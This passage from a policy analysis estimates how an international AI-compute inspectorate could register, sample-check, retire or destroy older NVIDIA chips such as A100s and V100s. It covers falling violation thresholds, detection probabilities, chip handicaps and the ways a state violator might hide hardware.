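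Plutonium is also radioactive, so equipment at a border can detect it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that chips give no such signal. Baker adds that uranium centrifuges scatter particles that inspectors can find later, and AI has no obvious equivalent. Chip inspectors therefore depend more on ownership records, which are worst for old chips. This makes it more urgent to register A100s while sellers still have their files. New chips are easier to track than uranium because fewer companies make them, which leaves inspectors more time for old chips.

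The nuclear inspection system took decades to build and still has gaps. If an AI inspectorate took as long to build, nearly every A100 would have failed by the time it was ready.

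## The cases compared, and how coverage should move over time

An inspectorate that starts in the next few years will have to cover chips of several ages. Suppose a country has five halls, each with 5,000 chips of a single type: V100s, A100s, H20s, H100s and B200s. Measured by 16-bit performance, the halls hold about 630, 1,600, 750, 5,000 and 11,400 H100-equivalents respectively, or roughly 19,000 in all. A university department there also owns 48 A100s. The table applies each approach to this country.

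| Approach | What it counts | What it leaves out | Where the effort falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling, extended from Shavit | Registered computing power | Consumer devices, unregistered chips | 59% of checks on B200s, 26% on H100s, 8% on A100s, 4% on H20s, 3% on V100s |
| MIRI's draft treaty | Every group above 16 H100-equivalents | The department's 48 A100s | All five halls, from the B200s on day 1 to the V100s and H20s by day 100 |
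| US export controls | Each chip's score, plus the total for data centres serving Chinese companies | V100s and, by score, H20s | Sales and transfers of A100s, H100s and B200s |
| Location checks | Chips that can sign a timed reply | V100s and probably most A100s | Automatic checks on B200s and perhaps Hopper chips, visits to the rest |
| Plan A, at its 2029 limit | Companies with over 2,800 H100-equivalents | The V100, A100 and H20 halls, if each has a separate owner | The H100 and B200 halls, and searches for hidden sites |
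| Nuclear safeguards | Usable stock, in units of one violation | Small exempted amounts, which stay on record | Few visits, because the whole country is below 100,000 H100-equivalents |

The nuclear approach looks lenient only because the example violation is five times the country's stock. If a violation meant a 10^25 FLOP run completed in 30 days, which takes about 9,700 H100-equivalents, the B200 hall alone would have enough compute for it. Inspectors following the nuclear approach would then divide their visits much as in the first row.

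None of these approaches exempts chips based on launch date. Old chips are exempt when they are slow, when their owner has only a few, or when they cannot sign a message. The closest thing to a published rule for dividing inspections by chip generation is Dean and Larsen's proposal for sampling AI projects. Each AI company would describe perhaps 30 of its projects that do not advance AI capabilities, chosen at random with odds proportional to the computing power each used.

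The proposals differ most on how much compute a training run must use to count as a violation. Koopmanschap and Barten list bans with thresholds ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. At 40% utilization, finishing a run in 30 days takes about 1,000 H100s or 3,100 A100s at the lowest threshold, and 975,000 H100s at the highest. All the Ampere chips working at the end of 2024 would have needed five weeks for a run at the highest threshold. A government that wants to stop only the largest of these runs has little reason to search universities for A100s, but one that wants to stop runs of 10^24 FLOP can hardly avoid searching them.

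The proposals also disagree about chips whose use nobody can verify. The MIRI Technical Governance Team would have owners switch them off, Plan A allows a small remainder, and American export officials mostly ignore slow chips.

### How the checks move from Ampere to Rubin

The sampling rule derived from Shavit's proposal gives each generation checks in proportion to its computing power. The next table applies it to successive stocks, with enough checks for a 95% chance of catching a violation of 100,000 H100-equivalents. The numbers are calculated from Epoch AI's estimates of NVIDIA's chips, and the 2027 rows are a projection. Some totals differ slightly from the sum of their rows due to rounding.

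| Stock | Volta | Ampere | Hopper | Blackwell | Rubin | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2022 | 3 | 22 | 0 | – | – | 26 |
| Early 2024 | 2 | 26 | 27 | – | – | 56 |
| End of 2024 | 2 | 25 | 91 | – | – | 118 |
| End of 2025 | 1 or 2 | 18 | 141 | 261 | – | 420 |
| End of 2027, at 16 bits | 0 | 7 | 115 | 750 | 570 | 1,440 |
| End of 2027, fastest format | 0 | 3 | 115 | 2,100 | 2,500 | 4,700 |

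Ampere's share of the checks keeps falling, to about 4% by the end of 2025, but the number of Ampere checks changes much less. Even the drop from 25 to 18 comes mostly from switching between Epoch AI's two series.

But the inspectorate has to grow with the stock of chips. If its budget had stayed at 118 checks, its chance of catching a violation would have fallen from 95% to 57% by the end of 2025, and would reach 22% by the end of 2027. Inspectors could not fix this by no longer checking Ampere chips, because that would free only a few checks.

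The projection assumes that worldwide sales of computing power keep growing 2.5-fold a year, reaching about 62 million H100-equivalents (measured at 8 bits) in 2027. That is slightly slower than the 2.7-fold growth in newly installed computing power that Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* reports for 2025. The projection also assumes that NVIDIA supplies two-thirds of the total, close to its current share, and sells only Blackwell chips in 2026 and only Rubin chips in 2027, and that chips last five years on average.

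On these assumptions, NVIDIA sells about 4.7 million Rubin chips by the end of 2027, compared with about 3.4 million Blackwells by the end of their first full year. Sales of the two generations will overlap in practice, so the split between them is less certain than the total. At 16 bits, Blackwell would still need more checks than Rubin at the end of 2027.

Training at 4 bits would change that. The last row rates each chip in its fastest floating-point format against an H100 at 8 bits, assuming that B300s make up four-fifths of Blackwell's computing power. Rubin then moves ahead of Blackwell, and the total more than triples. These ratings probably exaggerate the shift, because the B300 gained less in NVIDIA's 4-bit benchmark. This may also be the last such shift, since Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) finds little or no room to shrink number formats below 4 bits.

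Inspectors can give each generation the larger of its two check counts, so they don't need to guess which precision a violator will use. For Ampere, this means making 7 checks instead of 3.

### When inspectors can stop checking a generation

Koopmanschap and Barten start from the principle that any capacity large enough for a violation must be under some kind of control. The same principle gives a test for dropping a generation:

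usable remaining stock + everything else left unchecked < violation threshold

The second term covers unregistered chips, exempt groups, gaming cards and any military sites that a government keeps off the list. The test includes it because a violator can combine chips from all these sources.

At the end of 2024, Volta chips amounted to about 82,000 H100-equivalents. With a threshold of 100,000, inspectors could leave them unchecked if they were checking everything else. Ampere chips amounted to 830,000, far too many to leave unchecked. But if 158,000 A100s were missing from the registry, they would add 50,000 H100-equivalents to the unchecked total, and leaving Volta unchecked would exceed the threshold too.

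Volta's pass is also weaker than it looks, because the threshold of 100,000 H100-equivalents assumes a 10^26 FLOP run in 30 days. Volta's 82,000 H100-equivalents would finish the same run in 36, and if nobody is checking V100s, the extra six days would matter very little to the violator. For a generation that inspectors plan to ignore permanently, the threshold should be based on the longest run that would still matter. If that is a year, the threshold falls to about 8,000 H100-equivalents, and Volta's total is about ten times that.

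Dropping Volta would save inspectors two checks, but it would also create more work elsewhere. A violator could safely use every V100 and would need so little computing power from other generations that inspectors would have to make about 640 checks on Ampere and Hopper, instead of 116, to restore a 95% chance of detection. If chips wear out as Epoch AI assumes, Volta's true stock was closer to 50,000 H100-equivalents, but the other generations would still need about 230 checks.

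Dropping an older generation of chips saves effort only if finding and registering their owners takes a great deal of work, or if the extra checks on newer chips take almost none. Location checks might reduce that extra work to almost nothing, provided that inspectors trust the keys.

### How fast the threshold falls

If the agreement is meant to keep everyone below a fixed level of capability, inspectors also have to repeat the test, because algorithmic progress keeps lowering the violation threshold. The table starts with 100,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024 and doesn't account for chips added or retired afterwards.

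| Yearly reduction in computation | Source | Volta fails after | Threshold after a year | Checks needed on the end-2024 stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | Low end of Epoch AI's range | 105 days | 50,000 | 240 |
| 3-fold | Scher and Thiergart | 66 days | 33,000 | 355 |
| 6-fold | *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 40 days | 17,000 | 710 |
| 10-fold | Epoch AI's best guess | 31 days | 10,000 | 1,180 |
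| 60-fold | MIRI | 18 days | 1,700 | 7,100 |

The threefold rate that Scher and Thiergart use comes from a 2024 study, and several later estimates are higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combines models' estimated abilities with their training computation and release dates. Its central estimate is sixfold a year, but its results for different groups of models range from no improvement to 50-fold.

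Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of about tenfold, with an 80% interval from twofold to 50-fold. This is one writer's informal judgment, and the writer acknowledges that the evidence is poor. Companies often don't disclose their training computation, and benchmarks go out of date before they can show a long trend. Some trend lines are based on only a handful of models.

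The highest figure in the table, from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, is for how quickly the computation needed to match an existing ability falls. That is the rate that matters for a secret project copying a known model. The calculation gives different ability levels subjective weights. A commenter on the LessWrong copy thought 60-fold was too high but threefold was too low.

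Critics have attacked the lower estimates as well. Epoch AI's article describes Parker Whitfill's objection to one of the writer's papers, which assumed that every laboratory had equally good methods at any given time. Whitfill argued that this assumption could bias the result in either direction, and that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower. Another objection is that developers can tune models to do well on benchmarks, which makes progress look faster than it is. On the other hand, the estimates mostly miss improvements in training after a model's initial training, which has become a large part of how developers build reasoning models.

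A more basic criticism is that algorithmic progress may depend on the size of the training run. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares older and newer designs and finds that the improvements help large runs much more than small ones. An earlier estimate put ten years of progress at 22,000-fold, but the paper suggests that it could be as little as 20-fold for runs of 10^16 FLOP. This is somewhat reassuring about a single server of old chips, but less so about a hall of 31,000 A100s, because a 10^25 FLOP run there would be a billion times larger than those small runs. The evidence at that scale is also indirect, since the experiments stopped at about 10^18 FLOP.

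The same paper attributes most of the measured gain to one change, the move from an older design, the LSTM, to the transformer, which underlies today's language models. If future progress is as uneven, the threshold could stay level for years and then fall a hundredfold after one discovery. A treaty organisation would then need the power to resume checks at short notice on a generation of chips it had stopped inspecting, and a fixed annual schedule would not allow that.

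Better data may also explain much of the progress. One source of it is distillation, in which developers train a new model on the outputs of a stronger one. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97% of the original model's ability with about 3% of its training computation. A violator with access to a strong model could therefore lower its own threshold sharply and immediately, regardless of the average yearly rate of progress.

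This evidence doesn't establish a single rate, but a threefold yearly decline looks like a cautious planning figure. Even at the low end of Epoch AI's range, Volta would stop passing the test within four months. A falling threshold makes a larger difference for Ampere. With a fixed threshold of 100,000 H100-equivalents and a five-year average life, the surviving A100s would pass around the end of 2028, when roughly 290,000 would be left. If the threshold instead fell threefold each year, it would by then be about 1,200 H100-equivalents, or 3,900 A100s, and the number of surviving A100s would be about 75 times that limit.

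The falling threshold could also add more work than the growing stock. Between the end of 2024 and the end of 2027, growth in the stock multiplies the number of checks by about 12 at 16 bits. If the threshold also falls threefold each year, the number of checks grows another 27-fold, to around 39,000. If a ban on algorithm research worked, as the MIRI Technical Governance Team hopes, inspectors would avoid most of the 27-fold increase.

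If inspectors stopped tracking a generation of chips, it would be hard to find those chips again later. Koopmanschap and Barten find that a site of 1,000 H100-equivalents can use the same kind of cooling equipment as a hospital or hotel, and that one of 100 fits in a 12-metre container. If the registry lapsed while A100s changed hands, inspectors could not rebuild it from satellite images. They could instead end site visits for a generation but still require owners to report sales and moves, which would take inspectors much less work than a new search.

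### Reasons to discount old chips

AI companies stop using a chip for their largest models long before it fails. According to Epoch AI, the last frontier model trained on a leading chip is published a median of 3.9 years after the chip's release, with a range of 2.3 to 4.5 years across designs. Hopper may be near that point, although 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented clusters still mainly used Hopper chips in December 2025, according to the Institute for Progress. Companies move on because newer chips do more work per dollar and per watt, but a government running a secret project might accept higher costs to attract less attention.

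Limited memory is a good reason to discount the V100 but not the A100. Training usually takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, so a model with 405 billion parameters needs about 6.5 terabytes. That would fill 81 A100s with 80 gigabytes each, or 203 V100s with 32 gigabytes each. A violator with tens of thousands of either chip would have enough memory, but the V100s would lose more time sending data to each other.

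The connections between chips matter more if the chips are scattered. Inside a server, NVIDIA rates the A100's links at 600 gigabytes per second and the H100's at 900, so relative to its arithmetic speed, the A100 has about twice the H100's connection speed. DeepSeek also succeeded while relying heavily on H800s, which have slower links. A violator linking A100s across hundreds of universities over ordinary internet connections would lose far more of the chips' rated speed, and would probably try to move them into a few halls first. Inspectors who track sales and shipments might notice the move.

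Old chips use more power, which makes them easier to find but adds little to the cost of using them. A violator who gets 100,000 H100-equivalents from A100s instead of H100s needs about 81 megawatts more. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, that adds about $6 million to a 30-day run, while the 317,000 A100s would be worth about $1.9 billion at $6,000 each.

Failures could be a more serious obstacle. At the failure rate of Meta's H100s, 317,000 A100s running one job would have a failure every 15 minutes, and at the Titan supercomputer's higher rate, every 5 minutes. Each failure can stop the whole job while the system replaces a chip and reloads the last saved state, so the run might spend much of its time recovering. But a violator could use a tenth as many chips for ten times as long. The run would then take about 300 days, and at Meta's failure rate, its 31,700 A100s would have a failure every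 two and a half hours, which engineers can manage.

These handicaps can justify fewer checks, since halving the useful speed of every A100 would halve the number of checks needed for Ampere. They justify dropping Ampere altogether only if they bring its usable stock below the threshold. With the threshold fixed at 100,000, that would have required a loss of 88% of Ampere's rated computing power at the end of 2024. A loss of 74% would be enough by the end of 2026, with 1.2 million chips left, and about 55% a year later.

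Scattered, failing hardware could plausibly lose 55% of its computing power, so dropping Ampere could become reasonable around the end of 2027 if the threshold has not fallen, the registry is nearly complete and the violator is in a hurry. If the threshold instead fell threefold a year from the end of 2024, the handicaps would have to remove more than 98% of Ampere's computing power by the same date.

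### Destroying old chips instead of inspecting them

Once inspectors have watched a chip being crushed, they never have to recheck it, however far the threshold falls. Destruction therefore suits chips whose use is hard to verify. MIRI's draft treaty provides for certified destruction, and Koopmanschap and Barten expect governments to dismantle some of the hidden hardware they find. Nobody appears to have published a detailed destruction procedure.

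A sound procedure for retiring a chip would probably start with an inspector matching its serial number to the registry and switching it on. The inspector would then watch the owner destroy the silicon and memory, and the registry would record the date. Switching the chip on would help catch an owner who put a working A100's serial number on a dead one, handed in the dead one and kept the working one. Inspectors would still accept dead chips, but would examine them more closely and watch for owners who reported unusually many.

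Buying and destroying the old chips would cost more than inspecting them. At $6,000 each, buying the 1.2 million Ampere chips likely to survive at the end of 2026 would cost about $7.2 billion. At a threshold of 100,000, sampling them takes about 11 checks, or some 460 hours of staff time if each visit takes 40 hours. Even if the threshold fell threefold each year for three years and no chips wore out, a round of checks would take about 12,000 hours. The better argument for destruction is that inspectors may not recognize misuse of a chip that keeps no log.

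Governments could instead offer owners new chips for old. One Rubin chip does the work of about 13 A100s at 16 bits, so about 94,000 Rubin chips could replace all the surviving Ampere stock. Electricity demand would fall from roughly 690 megawatts to 235, based on the site-power figures used earlier. Excluding servers and buildings, the exchange would cost less than buying the A100s for cash if a Rubin chip cost under about $77,000. For comparison, Epoch AI uses $43,000 for a B300. Total computing power at 16 bits would stay the same, and so would the number of checks, but inspectors could make many of them remotely. At 4 bits, though, the new chips would be much more powerful than the ones they replaced, so a treaty might provide for fewer of them.

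Some governments would prefer to store old chips under seal, because they could reuse them if the agreement ended. For the same reason, storage gives the other side less assurance. A state with 317,000 A100s in a warehouse could break the seals and have enough hardware for the example violation, although it would still need to install and power the chips. Inspectors would also have to keep checking the seals.

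Storage and destruction don't cover chips that owners never declare, but destruction certificates would make those chips easier to count. Inspectors could subtract declared and destroyed chips from the number sold and investigate the rest. It is already too late to do this for many Ampere chips. If they last five years on average, between 0.8 and 1.2 million will have left service by the end of 2026, mostly without a certificate. If a government says that its missing A100s were scrapped years ago, inspectors may be unable to disprove it, and 317,000 A100s would be enough for a violation.
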